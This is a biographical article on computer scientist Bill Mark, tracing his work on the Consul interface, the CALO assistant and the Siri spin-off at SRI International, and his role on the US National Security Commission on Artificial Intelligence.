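# William (Bill) Mark: a career in AI research, at SRI International and on the US national security AI commission

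## What did Mark work on before he joined SRI in 1998?

William S. "Bill" Mark is an American computer scientist who joined SRI International in 1998 and ran its Information and Computing Sciences division, which does computing and AI research. The division's projects under him included CALO, a software assistant that led to Siri. He also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a 15-member body that Congress created in 2018. The commission issued its final report in March 2021. Mark is now a senior technology advisor at SRI. According to SRI International's *William Mark*, he works on bringing the institute's technology to market and on ways to use generative AI to make SRI more productive.

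SRI International is a nonprofit institute in Menlo Park, California, that does contract research for governments and companies. Stanford University founded it in 1946 as the Stanford Research Institute, and it became independent of the university in 1970.

In the 22 years between his doctorate and his arrival at SRI, Mark worked in university and industrial laboratories and at a company he helped found. The short biographies list these posts without dates, but papers, institute reports and a patent show when he held some of them.

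| Period | Place | Work |
|---|---|---|
| To 1976 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | Three degrees, the last a doctorate |
| Probably between 1976 and 1980 | General Motors Research Laboratories | Subject unknown |
| By 1980, to about 1982 or later | Information Sciences Institute, University of Southern California | The Consul project |
| Around 1987 | Savoir | Co-founder; software for factory control |
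| After Savoir | Lockheed's Palo Alto laboratories | Director of Information and Computing Sciences |
| Until 1998 | National Semiconductor | Head of the System Technology Group |

Mark first worked on programs that figure out what a person is asking for, then on factory software, before moving on to managing other people's research on electronic systems.

### MIT and the reformulation model

Mark earned bachelor's and master's degrees in electrical engineering and computer science at MIT in 1973 and stayed on for his doctorate. William A. Martin supervised his thesis, *The reformulation model of expertise* (1976). MIT's library catalogue lists it under artificial intelligence, business consultants, personnel management and computer programs for management information systems, so the expertise in the title was at least partly that of a business consultant.

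Consulting makes sense as a test case because clients describe their problems in business terms, and much of a consultant's skill lies in recognising each one as a familiar kind of problem. "Reformulation" most naturally means that step, restating a problem in terms an expert already knows how to handle. This is an inference from the title and from Mark's next documented project, in which restating requests was the central method.

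Martin was then building OWL, a language for knowledge representation, the part of AI concerned with recording facts and concepts in a form from which a program can draw inferences. Szolovits, Hawkinson and Martin (1977), in *An Overview of OWL, A Language for Knowledge Representation*, contrasted it with two common approaches. Some AI researchers wrote everything a program needed as propositions and left a general problem solver to work out what to do. Programmers who needed working applications wrote the knowledge into the program's steps, which made the program inflexible and hard to understand. OWL represented procedures in the same form as facts, so a program could examine both and explain how it worked to someone who knew the subject but not the computer.

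OWL's concepts take their form from English. Each one pairs a genus, which gives its general kind, with a specializer, which distinguishes it from other concepts of that kind. A dog's tail is (TAIL DOG), and since a dog is an animal, the system places (TAIL DOG) under (TAIL ANIMAL). To carry out a request, OWL's interpreter searches upward through this taxonomy for the most specific stored plan that fits. It uses a general deductive scheme only if every plan fails. Szolovits and colleagues thought a program would need many specific plans to perform at an expert level, because human experts also seemed to do much of their ordinary work from fixed routines.

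If the reading of "reformulation" above is right, Mark's thesis dealt with how to recognise a client's problem as one that a ready solution solves. A stock of such solutions helps only when someone can do this. It is uncertain how far he used OWL itself. Szolovits and colleagues list several related MIT programs in their references, including one for designing procurement systems, but not Mark's thesis. The links between the two are Martin, the laboratory's interest in business problems and the date.

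Mark probably worked at the General Motors Research Laboratories next, in the late 1970s. The biographies list his posts from latest to earliest, and General Motors comes last, after the Information Sciences Institute.

### Consul: from a request to an operation

By 1980 Mark was at the Information Sciences Institute, a research centre of the University of Southern California in Marina del Rey. According to a survey of the institute's projects in AI Magazine that year, he was building a system called Consul with David Wilczynski and Robert Lingard. Consul was a natural-language interface, software that lets people operate a computer in ordinary language. It was for people who had little experience of computing and needed several separate programs, such as those for mail and text editing. The team wanted one interface that would accept requests in English for any of these programs, explain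 how they worked and describe errors in terms the user could follow.

The project was small: the institute had 137 staff in 1981, and Information Sciences Institute's *ISI annual report 1981* (1981) lists five of them on Consul, the original three plus Thomas Lipkis and Bill Swartout. Swartout came from the same MIT laboratory as Mark, where he had written a program that advised doctors on the heart drug digitalis and explained its advice. Mark's name comes first in the 1981 list, though neither list names a leader. The publications give a better idea of who did what. Mark wrote the papers on inference alone, starting with *Rule-Based Inference in Large Knowledge Bases* (1980), while Wilczynski wrote about how Consul acquired knowledge of new services and Lipkis about the program that sorted its concepts.

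All of Consul's knowledge was in KL-ONE, a representation language that Ronald Brachman and others had developed. A KL-ONE concept is a structured description. The concept of a message, for instance, has "roles" for a sender and a receiver, and restrictions on what may fill them. Concepts form a taxonomy in which a narrower description sits below a broader one and inherits its properties. Because a concept's structure determines its position, a program called a classifier can work out where a new description belongs.

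The taxonomy by itself holds definitions, not facts. Schmolze and Brachman's *Proceedings of the 1981 KL-One Workshop* (1982) includes an example from Brachman and Hector Levesque of the confusion this can cause. Suppose that a network has two concepts under "elephant", Indian and African. Counting them does not show how many kinds of elephant there are, because anyone can define more concepts, such as circus elephants or small male elephants, without changing anything in the world. Facts about actual objects need separate treatment, so KL-ONE represented each object by a marker called a nexus, to which a program could attach descriptions.

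In rough outline, Consul first turned the user's English request into a KL-ONE description, which the classifier placed in the taxonomy. This description was still in the user's terms, which seldom matched an operation that the mail program or text editor could perform. Inference rules then redescribed the request, and the classifier placed the new description in the taxonomy as well. The team called this process mapping, and its aim was to produce a description of an operation that a service could execute. If the system could not fulfil the request, it was supposed to explain why.

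In *Representation and Inference in the Consul System*, Mark (1981) described the method as a mapping between detailed descriptions of users and of systems, used both to translate requests and to provide explanations. The team also kept separate contexts in the knowledge base for the beliefs of the system, the user and the programmer who built a service. In principle, this design can represent a user's mistake about a program as well as the program's real behaviour.

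Consul's weak point was the labour of describing every service in enough detail for the mapping to work. Mark conceded that the approach would be infeasible if the people who built the services had to do all of this work. Consul therefore had a general, built-in model of what interactive services do, and a component that fitted each new service into that model through a dialogue with the builder. According to Wilczynski (1981), in *Knowledge Acquisition in the Consul System*, this component translated descriptions of the new program's functions and classified them interactively. Where the program's specification differed from what the built-in model predicted, the component generated inference rules to bridge the gap.

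### A worked example from the mail service

Mark's paper "Realization", which he gave at the 1981 workshop, follows Consul's reasoning through a small case. Realization is the step that connects descriptions with actual objects. The classifier can tell from definitions alone that every message from Jones is a message, but not whether a particular message has a certain history.

The knowledge base in the example contains three messages, numbered 8, 9 and 10, and two events in which somebody sees a message, one involving message 9 and the other message 10. The system then receives a new description, "messages that have been seen", which might come from a user's request for a list of old mail.

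The classifier compares the new description with the descriptions of the three messages. Each of the three would fit under the new description if not for the condition about seeing, which is a matter of fact. The classifier therefore pairs the new description with each message and passes the three pairs to a second program, the realizer.

The realizer tests each pair in both directions. It first checks whether the description "message 8" might apply to everything the new description covers. It rules this out immediately, because the description of message 8 includes a sender, a receiver and an identifier that the new description lacks. It then checks whether the new description applies to message 8 by looking for a seeing event with message 8 as its object, and finds none. It does find such events for messages 9 and 10, and attaches the new description to both. Before doing so, it has to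 establish that "message 9" can refer to only one object, because otherwise the event might concern another message that fit the same description.

A second description in the paper, "messages from Jones to Smith when both were logged on", is harder to represent because KL-ONE had no convenient way to express the condition about logging on. The Consul team dealt with such cases by attaching ordinary program code to the concept. The realizer ran the code, which returned true for message 9 and false for message 8, and acted on the answer. But nothing in the knowledge base then showed why the two messages differed. Mark called this "certainly undesirable". It was a problem for Consul because the system was supposed to explain its results with the same knowledge it used to carry out requests, and it could not explain reasons that existed only inside a procedure.

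Mark also acknowledged the realizer's limits. Any new description might in principle apply to any object in the system, and checking them all would need "a seemingly boundless use of resources". His realizer ran only when the classifier added a certain type of description, and it looked only at closely related concepts. It also assumed that the knowledge base already contained every object that mattered. He wrote that the realizer worked "given a rather restricted view of the real world".

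He was one of fourteen researchers admitted to the workshop's three days of technical sessions, and he wrote up the discussions on realization and on how KL-ONE should represent individuals. The Consul team's joint statement in Schmolze and Brachman's volume is favourable to the language but identifies specific gaps. KL-ONE had no framework for quantification (statements about "all" or "some" things of a kind), and its treatment of individuals was ambiguous. The team had also had little success in representing processes, such as the effect of an action or the difference between an event that might happen and one that did. This was a serious problem for an interface whose purpose was to carry out actions, but the team did not blame KL-ONE, since nobody else seemed to have solved it.

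A prototype was working by 1981, and Mark reported that it could handle natural requests and provide explanations for a mail service. This was evidence that the mapping could work when the designers had modelled the service themselves. Showing that one interface could work for many services, which was the larger aim, would still require at least a second service, ideally one that an outside programmer had added through Wilczynski's dialogue.

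Work on Consul continued for at least another year. Information Sciences Institute's *ISI annual report 1982* (1982) lists it as a current project, and Mark's *Natural-language help in the Consul system* (1982) appeared that June in the proceedings of the National Computer Conference in Houston.

### Savoir: from requests to design

The next firm date is 2 November 1987, when Mark and two former colleagues from the Information Sciences Institute applied for a US patent on factory software. The colleagues were Lipkis, who had written about the KL-ONE classifier, and Melvin Pirtle, who had worked at the institute on a version of the programming language Lisp. The Canadian version of the patent, Lipkis, Mark and Pirtle's *Design System Using Visual Language* (1992), belonged to Savoir and a second company, Flexis Control. Mark co-founded Savoir, which made software tools for flexible manufacturing,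 and he helped design its Flexis product, according to the Computer History Museum's short biography, *William Mark*.

The patent concerns the "factory cell", a group of machines such as robots and vision systems that have to work together. Each machine has its own controller and runs at its own pace. Engineers already had design aids for automating a single robot, but it was harder to write the logic for coordinating many devices that run in parallel and exchange messages.

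The system in the patent let an engineer draw this logic as a chart in Grafcet, an international standard for showing a control process as a sequence of steps. The engineer filled in the details in a conventional programming language such as C or Lisp. The software could then run the chart on the screen, highlighting the active steps and showing the changing values of variables and the messages passed between processes. The engineer could replace an emulated machine with a real one over the factory network while the rest remained emulated. When the design was ready, the software translated it into instructions and sent them to the computers on the factory floor.

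The software generated the working control program directly from the engineer's charts, so Lipkis and colleagues regarded the two as equivalent. They insisted that this differed from the usual kind of simulation, in which somebody builds a second model to resemble a system and the two can drift apart. An engineer could also load the current state of the running system into the design version and look for a fault there while the factory kept working.

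The equivalence holds for the control program, not the machinery. The chart doesn't include problems such as a worn gripper or a part that arrives crooked unless someone adds them. A patent is evidence of what its inventors designed, but not of how well the design sold or how many factories used it.

Mark's work moved from office software to factories, but the designs in both areas were meant to keep a system's description consistent with the system itself. The Consul team wanted a single knowledge base, open to inspection, for requests, explanations and the description of new services. In the patent, the user specifies, designs and implements a control system through a single common representation. Consul was for people who did not understand the software and needed something to interpret their requests, while the Savoir system was for engineers who knew what they wanted to build and needed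 help building it. This shift had already begun in Consul, which included a programming environment for the people who built services.

### Lockheed and National Semiconductor

After Savoir, Mark became director of Information and Computing Sciences at Lockheed's research laboratories in Palo Alto. This was his first plainly managerial title, and from this point his biographies describe groups he ran instead of systems he designed. He kept some connection with research, and in October 1992 he and Janet Kolodner wrote the guest editors' introduction to an issue of the magazine now called *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. Kolodner was a leading figure in case-based reasoning, a branch of AI in which a program solves a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one.

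Just before joining SRI, Mark headed the System Technology Group at the chip maker National Semiconductor, which designed whole silicon-based systems. According to the Computer History Museum's biography, the group's work included designing hardware and software together, integrating digital signal processing, and reconfigurable computing, which uses circuits that engineers can rearrange after manufacture. It is unclear how much of the technical work Mark did himself. The biography, which dates from his early years at SRI, lists his own research interests as system design and "smart spaces" and doesn't mention natural language.

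SRI announced his appointment on 1 June 1998, as vice president in charge of Information and Computing Sciences.

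## How did Mark lead SRI's computing division, and what does he do now?

Mark took charge of a division whose work went well beyond AI. In his early years there, according to the Computer History Museum, it worked on information security, speech and language, computer vision, automated planning and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that a system behaves correctly. Its projects included software to detect intruders on computer networks.

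By April 2011 Mark directed 250 scientists, according to Roush's *From Smartphones to Smart Spaces* (2011), an interview with him for the technology news site Xconomy. Later biographies give the same number and divide the researchers among four laboratories, but they list different fields. The Center for Automotive Research's *Dr. William S. Mark* lists autonomy, data analytics, machine vision, trusted systems, virtual personal assistance and computational biology. A version from the advisory firm Constellation Research lists machine learning first and omits autonomy, data analytics and vision.

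These lists are better evidence of what the division wanted to advertise than of what its researchers did. SRI still had a Center for Vision Technologies in 2026, for example. The other laboratories that year were the AI Center (which dates from 1966), the Speech Technology and Research Laboratory and the Computer Science Laboratory. SRI said the division had more than 200 research and technical staff and averaged over $100 million a year in funding.

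Mark was still a vice president in April 2013. That month he took part in a public conversation with SRI's chief executive, Curt Carlson, described in the Computer History Museum's *Innovating the Future* (2013). By November 2016 he was the division's president. He led the same division under both titles, so the promotion may not have changed his job much.

The federal government paid for more than 80 per cent of SRI's research in 2010, according to Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010). The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets nonprofits keep the rights to inventions from federally funded work, so SRI could do research for a government agency and then license the results to a company or form a new company, called a spin-off, to sell the technology. SRI as a whole began more than 2,000 projects a year, and only three or four led to spin-offs.

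Anyone at SRI who proposed a spin-off had to explain the need for the technology, its approach, its benefits and its competition. A commercialisation board looked for weaknesses in the case and could pay for work to resolve them. Mark went through this process with the idea that became Siri.

### CALO, an assistant that was supposed to learn

The research behind that idea began in July 2003, when DARPA (2003), the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, awarded SRI $22 million for the first phase of a five-year project on software assistants. Carnegie Mellon University received $7 million for a separate assistant under the same programme. SRI called its project CALO, at first short for "Cognitive Agent that Learns and Observes" and later for "Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes". The name echoes a Latin word for a soldier's assistant.

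SRI shared the work with 20 other institutions, including Stanford, MIT and Boeing. SRI's *Artificial intelligence* gives later totals of $150 million and more than 300 researchers, though it is unclear whether the money funded CALO alone or DARPA's whole programme.

DARPA wanted systems that could reason, learn from experience, take advice, explain themselves and handle new situations. The systems were eventually meant for military commanders and their staff, but CALO's researchers built an assistant for office work. Mark told Xconomy that DARPA had asked for this because the team included about 20 universities, and offices were the one setting everyone on it knew. The researchers could also use the software themselves while developing it.

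Mark considered learning essential because of the "enormous burden" of putting all the necessary knowledge into such a system and keeping it current. He had faced this problem with Consul. The hope for CALO was that it would learn much of this knowledge from its user.

To do so, CALO needed some model of the user's working life. It had an ontology, a structured description of the kinds of things the program dealt with and how they were related, and learning algorithms that could extend it. An office desktop program called IRIS connected CALO to the user's work. According to SRI's *75 Years of Innovation*, the finished system could organise information, track tasks, schedule events, help prepare documents, find resources and assist in meetings.

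Red Herring's *The invisible secretary* (2003) describes a bolder plan for an assistant that might find the cheapest flight, book it and cancel any meetings that clashed with the trip. If the user approved of how it handled such tasks, it would start to do them on its own. CALO had to pass a test every year before DARPA would let it move to the next stage. Evaluators asked it 153 questions of the kind an administrative assistant might have to answer. They tried to separate what it had learned in use from what its developers had built in, since it could otherwise have passed on built-in knowledge alone.

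*The CALO meeting assistant system* (Tur, Stolcke and colleagues, 2010) describes a part of CALO that recorded and transcribed conversations among several people in meetings and analysed their meaning. This was harder than taking dictation from one person because the speakers were talking to each other and often used specialist terms.

Mark shared the post of principal investigator on CALO, the researcher who answers to the funder for a project. Xconomy gives him that title, and Ray Perrault, who led the AI Center from 1988 to 2017, was co-principal investigator from 2002 to 2009, according to SRI's *Distinguished Computer Scientist*. Adam Cheyer was CALO's chief architect by September 2003. The available accounts credit Mark with directing the work towards an office assistant, but not with designing particular components.

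### From CALO to Siri

Around the same time, Mark was working with Norman Winarsky, an SRI vice president, on a separate internal study they code-named Vanguard. Mobile phone companies were losing revenue from voice calls and hoped to replace it with revenue from data services, but customers weren't using these services nearly enough. Mark and Winarsky thought the services were too hard to use. The carriers and handset makers they interviewed largely agreed, and some began to sponsor research on the problem.

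They had seen a need through Vanguard, and CALO gave them an idea of how to meet it, with software that knew something about its user and about what it could do in a given setting. In late 2006 they brought in Cheyer, and the three of them developed the idea of a mobile assistant and took it to SRI's commercialisation board. The board recommended a possible chief executive, Dag Kittlaus, a former telecoms executive who was then an entrepreneur-in-residence at SRI.

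Kittlaus joined in mid-2007 and put together a demonstration comparing how the assistant and its competitors, including Google, would handle the same problem. Xconomy reported that the demonstration persuaded the board. Cheyer left SRI to run engineering at the new company, while Mark stayed at SRI. Tom Gruber, a user experience specialist, became the third founder.

SRI dates the spin-off to 2007, which fits the timing of the decision to launch it. The company raised its first $8.5 million only in October 2008 and another $15.5 million in November 2009. Apple bought it in 2010 for a reported $150 million to $250 million and made Siri part of the iPhone 4S in October 2011.

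Mark and Winarsky had identified a real demand but had not foreseen everything that made Siri work. Siri's developers first expected people to type their requests. Then speech recognition from outside companies became good enough to use, and in June 2009 Apple released the iPhone 3GS, the first model with enough processing power and bandwidth for Siri. Winarsky, who sat on Siri's board, told Xconomy that they "happened to be at the right place at the right time".

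Siri had technical ancestors besides CALO. Weber's *Secrets of Siri* traces the product to decades of work on combining separate AI components into one useful assistant, by Cheyer, Didier Guzzoni, David Martin, Luc Julia and others, at SRI and elsewhere. Guzzoni, who became Siri's chief scientist, worked with the founders to develop Active Ontologies, a method for building AI modules and making them work together.

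| Person | Part in CALO | Part in Siri |
|---|---|---|
| Bill Mark | A principal investigator | Studied the market with Winarsky; helped develop the idea and propose it inside SRI |
| Ray Perrault | Co-principal investigator | No specific part documented |
| Adam Cheyer | Chief architect | Helped develop the proposal; co-founder and head of engineering |
| Norman Winarsky | No specific part documented | Studied the market with Mark; helped propose the company; board member |
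| Dag Kittlaus | None documented | Co-founder and chief executive |
| Tom Gruber | None documented | Co-founder; user experience |
| Didier Guzzoni | None documented | Chief scientist; helped develop Active Ontologies |

The label "Siri architect" comes from the headline of Voicebot's *Siri Architect Grapples With How to Make AI Less Artificial* (2016), a short summary of a PCMag article about Mark. The label suggests that he designed the software, but Cheyer and Guzzoni have a much better claim to that. The summary calls him one of the people behind Siri's creation, which is fair. However, most of the detail about his contribution comes from interviews that he and Winarsky gave to Xconomy, in which they naturally focused on the part they knew best.

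### Other spin-offs and board seats

Several smaller companies also drew on the division's research. Tempo AI made a smart calendar and later became part of Salesforce. Trapit collected news for its users, and Desti was a travel guide. Kasisto developed one of the first conversational chatbots for banks. Mark's biographies also list Jist, area17 and Ambit. According to SRI's *Information and Computing Sciences*, the division has created more than $1 billion through spin-offs. The figure is promotional and has no breakdown, so it is hard to tell how much came from Siri or what Mark contributed to the rest.

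Mark sat on the boards of Kasisto and Jist, according to the Center for Automotive Research, but Constellation Research lists only the Kasisto seat. He may have held that seat for some years, because Sonr's *Kasisto, Inc. overview*, a directory entry that includes a funding round from July 2021, still lists him as a board member. However, directories are often slow to remove people.

The banking software company Backbase bought Kasisto in June 2026 (Huspen, 2026, *Bank chatbot platform Kasisto acquired by Backbase*). A buyer normally replaces the board of a company it takes over, so Mark has probably left Kasisto's board if he hadn't already. His current SRI biography mentions no board seats.

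### Rooms that listen and machines that converse

Soon after he arrived at SRI, Mark published an article of his own, *Turning Pervasive Computing Into Mediated Spaces* (1999), about what would happen when computers became part of furniture, walls and clothing. He expected people to stop dealing with them mainly through a screen and keyboard. In most interactions, the system would respond to what people were already saying and doing.

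This would make physical space matter in a way it hadn't for desktop computers. A room can hold several people, who come and go and mostly pay attention to one another. People also associate places with particular events and routines. Mark proposed a "mediated space", a room that could follow a conversation among several people and take part in it. The room would build a context by recording what happened there and importing information from outside. People could search this record directly, and they would add to it just by talking and gesturing.

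Mark divided the unsolved problems into two groups. Behind the scenes, devices had to describe themselves to one another, coordinate their activities and maintain the shared context. At the interface, designers needed a metaphor to help people understand what the room was doing, and the software had to follow ordinary speech between people. Following such speech is much harder than obeying commands, because people talking to each other don't adjust what they say for a machine.

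In the interview with Roush twelve years later, Mark explained why he would put computing into a room when people already carried phones. He said that most of the time he was at home or in a meeting, not mobile, and that he used a mobile device because that was what he had. Looking at one during a meeting was distracting and could be rude, whereas microphones and cameras in the room would stay out of the way. He added that people should know the room was listening.

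In his examples, a meeting room might detect that a colleague had made a newer version of the presentation on the screen and offer to show it. It might also summarise a meeting for someone who had missed it, point out a task assigned to them and play back the four minutes in which it came up. A classroom that had "seen" years of seventh-grade algebra could recognise a pupil's pattern of mistakes and suggest to the teacher examples that had helped before.

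Mark told Roush that researchers were still looking for the right uses for smart environments, and that some people found them merely "weird". He expected homes and offices to change slowly, because people replace buildings much less often than cars. He also thought phones and smart rooms could work together. For instance, pupils' own devices could become part of a classroom's computing system.

Siri could work out what a person wanted and assemble services to provide it, but Mark regarded this as only a first step, because people rarely give an assistant one instruction and stop there. If someone asks for a dinner suggestion and the system offers a pasta recipe, for example, the person might reply that they don't want pasta but like the ingredients. To interpret this, the system has to keep track of what it just suggested and work out which parts the person is rejecting. Mark said that most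 systems at the time did not understand their own previous remarks. A system also had to answer quickly, and sensibly enough each time to give the user confidence that it had understood.

Mark thought this kind of dialogue could help with tax enquiries, where callers faced long waits and complicated rules. He expected conventional search to remain important ten years later. He told Roush that home robots would "unequivocally" come, but he wouldn't promise them by 2021. He was also interested in whether machines could give lonely elderly people company as well as physical help.

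By 2016 Mark was putting more emphasis on trust. According to Voicebot, he told an AI conference in San Francisco that the industry needed to make AI "less artificial". Most systems still relied on explicit rules to decide what to say next. He wanted researchers to use deep learning, in which a program learns patterns from large amounts of data, so that machines could hold conversations in real time. He thought people would trust machines more if they behaved more like humans, especially if they got better at inferring what a person meant. He also returned to the subject of elderly people, describing a "Super Siri" that would use sensors in the home, bring in family members and help people recall their past.

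Later systems have met his expectations about conversation. Deep learning has made it possible for chatbots to keep track of a long exchange and take corrections like the one about the pasta. Ordinary office software also produces meeting summaries with task lists, but it usually runs on people's own computers and phones, and few rooms have built-in systems that follow the meeting. Smart speakers brought assistants into homes, though they mostly respond only to commands. The classroom that learns from generations of pupils is still far from common.

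AI assistants have improved more slowly at completing tasks than at conversation. Weber argued that generative AI had made conversation fluent but was only beginning to solve the problem of coordinating many services to complete a task. Agents have improved much since then, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Apple announced a long-awaited overhaul of Siri in June 2026.

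Mark linked human-like conversation to trust, but that link now looks weaker. A chatbot can infer someone's intent correctly, reply fluently and still give a false answer, so people may trust a natural-sounding system more than they should. Dimitra Vergyri, who now runs Mark's old division, also wants systems that understand what people mean, but on SRI's page about the division she asks for transparency and integrity as well.

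### His successors and present work

Mark had stepped down as division head by April 2024. Printed Electronics Now's *SRI Names Patrick Lincoln Division President* (2024) reported Lincoln's promotion on 11 April. Lincoln had joined SRI in 1989 and directed its Computer Science Laboratory. He probably took over directly from Mark, but SRI did not name his predecessor or date the handover, so the exact date Mark left is uncertain.

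Vergyri became interim leader in October 2025 and president in May 2026. She had been at SRI since 2000 and had led its speech laboratory since 2015. The biographies from Constellation Research and the Center for Automotive Research are out of date, because they still describe Mark as head of the division.

Mark is still at SRI, where he also worked while serving on the national security commission. His title is Senior Technology Advisor, Commercialization. Half of the job is commercial and continues his work with Vanguard and Siri. The other half is work on generative AI within the institute. SRI's biography of him gives no examples or results of the generative AI work, so it is too early to tell whether it has made a difference.

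## What part did Mark play in the national security AI commission?

Mark served on the NSCAI, which advised Congress and the president from 2019 to 2021. He attended at least one meeting of its group on the government's AI workforce, and his name is on the commission's reports. The released records that mention him contain no remark or proposal attributed to him, so it is unclear how much he influenced the commission's conclusions.

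### How Congress created the commission

Elise Stefanik, a Republican representative from New York, introduced a bill for an AI commission in March 2018. Congress then created the NSCAI through section 1051 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, which became law that August. The commission, an independent body within the executive branch, was to consider how the United States could advance AI to meet its national security and defence needs.

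Early planning papers from NSCAI (2020) list nine subjects that Congress wanted it to study, including American competitiveness, research, the workforce, foreign investment, the risks of military AI, ethics and the sharing of training data. A tenth item allowed the commission to study anything else it thought relevant to the common defence.

Cabinet secretaries filled three of the commission's fifteen seats, and the senior Republican and senior Democrat on each of six congressional committees filled the other twelve. According to the NSCAI list of nominations, Defense Secretary James Mattis chose Mark and Andrew Moore, who became head of Google's cloud AI business. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross chose Gilman Louie, a venture capitalist. Members of Congress chose the chair, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the vice chair, former deputy defense secretary Robert Work.

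The list gives no reasons for the nominations, but Mark was an obvious candidate for a defence secretary to consider because he ran a division with a long history of defence-funded research. The draft biography that the commission held in December 2018 closely matched one from his early years at SRI and did not mention CALO or Siri, so it did little to explain the choice. NSCAI's *Commissioner Bios*, an appendix to the final report, has a newer version that names Siri and three other spin-offs. It also says that he headed a research group at the Information Sciences Institute, but the institute's staff lists from the time do not make this clear.

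### Closed meetings and a lawsuit

The full commission met five times between March 2019 and January 2020, always in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit, asked for the commission's records and access to its meetings under two federal laws. The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to release existing records on request, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires advisory bodies to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their papers as they go along. EPIC sued in September 2019 after the commission and the Defense Department failed to comply.

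The government argued that the commission was exempt from the first law. Judge Trevor McFadden disagreed in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (December 2019) and refused to dismiss EPIC's claims to the records. The government also argued that one body could not be subject to both laws. In June 2020 he rejected this too, reasoning that the commission could release its past records on request and open its future work to the public.

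The commission held its first public meeting on 20 July 2020. Schmidt opened it by praising transparency and thanking the public for its interest, according to Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020). EPIC and the commission settled their records case a year later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021). By then EPIC had obtained thousands of pages, which contain most of what is known about Mark's participation.

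The releases are incomplete. In an index explaining its redactions, NSCAI (2020) said it had withheld its staff's impressions, takeaways and planned next steps from a working-group meeting because they came before any final decision. Even complete summaries might not reveal much about individual members, because the summaries usually give a group's conclusions without naming who argued for them.

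### Mark in the workforce group

The commission divided its early work among small groups. Summaries from 2019 show which members attended four of the meetings:

| Group | Meeting | Commissioners present |
|---|---|---|
| International cooperation and competitiveness | 7 May 2019 | Jason Matheny, Chris Darby, Gilman Louie |
| AI research | 28 June 2019 | Andrew Moore, Eric Schmidt, Eric Horvitz |
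| National security applications | 9 September 2019 | Safra Catz, Katharina McFarland, Andy Jassy, Steve Chien |
| National security workforce | 9 September 2019 | José-Marie Griffiths, Bill Mark, Mignon Clyburn |

Mark's only confirmed attendance is at the workforce group's meeting, although his career might suggest that he would join the research group. Griffiths, the president of Dakota State University, chaired the workforce group. Its broad first plan covered schools, the future of work and public trust in AI. By April 2019, it had chosen to begin with AI in military education, promotion and careers, according to a discussion paper in the files of NSCAI (2020).

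The NSCAI (2020) agenda for 9 September lists Mark, Griffiths, Clyburn and Work as attendees. The later summary omits Work, who was due to speak to the applications group at the Pentagon that morning. The summary is therefore better evidence of who attended, and it confirms that Mark did.

The all-day meeting took place at the commission's offices in Arlington, Virginia. Speakers from universities and government scholarship programmes discussed how to attract students, and federal personnel officials covered hiring rules and pay. Representatives of McKinsey, Lockheed Martin and Booz Allen Hamilton described how large contractors built their own AI teams. In the afternoon, the members met with two Pentagon bodies, the Defense Innovation Board and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, to discuss a common description of AI jobs.

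NSCAI's *Working Group on Maintaining Global Leadership in AI Research* (2019), a set of summaries that also covers the workforce group, gives the members' conclusions. They thought the government was unlikely to match private salaries but could compete through scholarships and the appeal of public service. They considered a team's organisation as important as its number of experts. They wanted central hubs of expertise that could support AI workers elsewhere in the government, and they thought slow, cautious personnel offices held up progress as much as technical problems did.

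Mark had spent two decades managing researchers in Silicon Valley, so he probably knew the competition for AI talent firsthand. But any of the three commissioners or the invited speakers could have raised these points. Mark may also have attended other meetings of the group. The commission released one earlier summary with the list of attendees blank, and the agenda for a June 2019 meeting does not list the commissioners expected to attend.

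The emails that EPIC obtained add little about Mark's role. Its releases up to February 2021 include sets from Schmidt, Catz, Horvitz, Jassy and Moore, but none from Mark. He appears in the Moore emails (NSCAI, 2020) as one recipient of a message telling all the commissioners how to set up their official accounts. He may still have used the telephone, spoken to staff in person or sent emails that EPIC never received.

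In May 2019 Mark's SRI colleague Ray Perrault, who had helped lead CALO, briefed the research group on AI research around the world. He spoke for the AI Index, an annual survey of the field based at Stanford. There is no sign that Mark arranged the briefing.

Mark did not testify when a House subcommittee reviewed the commission's work in September 2020. The House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021) lists the witnesses as Schmidt, Work, Griffiths and Clyburn. Two of them had been at the workforce meeting with Mark, which suggests that the group had other people to speak for it. Recordings of the public meetings from July 2020 onwards are the most likely place to find his own remarks.

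NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) addressed the workforce group's subject, proposing faster security clearances for AI specialists, hiring based on past work instead of CVs, and AI training for personnel staff. The House's version of the next defence bill included 11 provisions based on the commission's proposals, and most of these provisions concerned the workforce. The commission later called for a reserve corps of technical experts and a Digital Service Academy to train technologists for the government. Clyburn presented the academy proposal, according to GovCIO Media's *AI Commission Pushes for Digital Workforce Reform*.

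### The final report

The commission approved its final report at a public meeting on 1 March 2021, and two House subcommittees held a hearing on it on 12 March. The mistake of dating the report to October could have arisen because Congress had originally wanted it in October 2020. The commission published a different document that month, NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations*. It then closed in October 2021, as *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted* (Leishman, 2021) had reported it would.

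The report is over 700 pages long. Besides the workforce proposals, three of its themes are close to Mark's experience: public funding for research, military use of AI, and how far people should trust AI systems.

The commission began its argument with the shortage of money for academic research. According to the research group's summary, the National Science Foundation funded $165 million of AI proposals in 2018 but could not fund another $190 million of highly rated ones. Federal funding for computer science had risen by 12.7 per cent in five years, while the number of tenure-track university posts in the field had grown by 118 per cent. More researchers were competing for each grant, and academics were leaving for industry at an increasing rate.

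The government had requested $973 million for non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2020. In March 2020 the commission asked Congress to provide $2 billion for 2021. Its final report proposed doubling the budget every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.

That target was still a long way off in May 2024, when the Senate AI Working Group urged Congress in *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) to reach it "as soon as possible". For comparison, the National Science Foundation's whole budget for every field of science was then about $9 billion a year. The government has therefore almost certainly missed the 2026 target. The exact shortfall is hard to calculate because agencies differ in what they count as AI research, a problem officials described to the commission in 2019.

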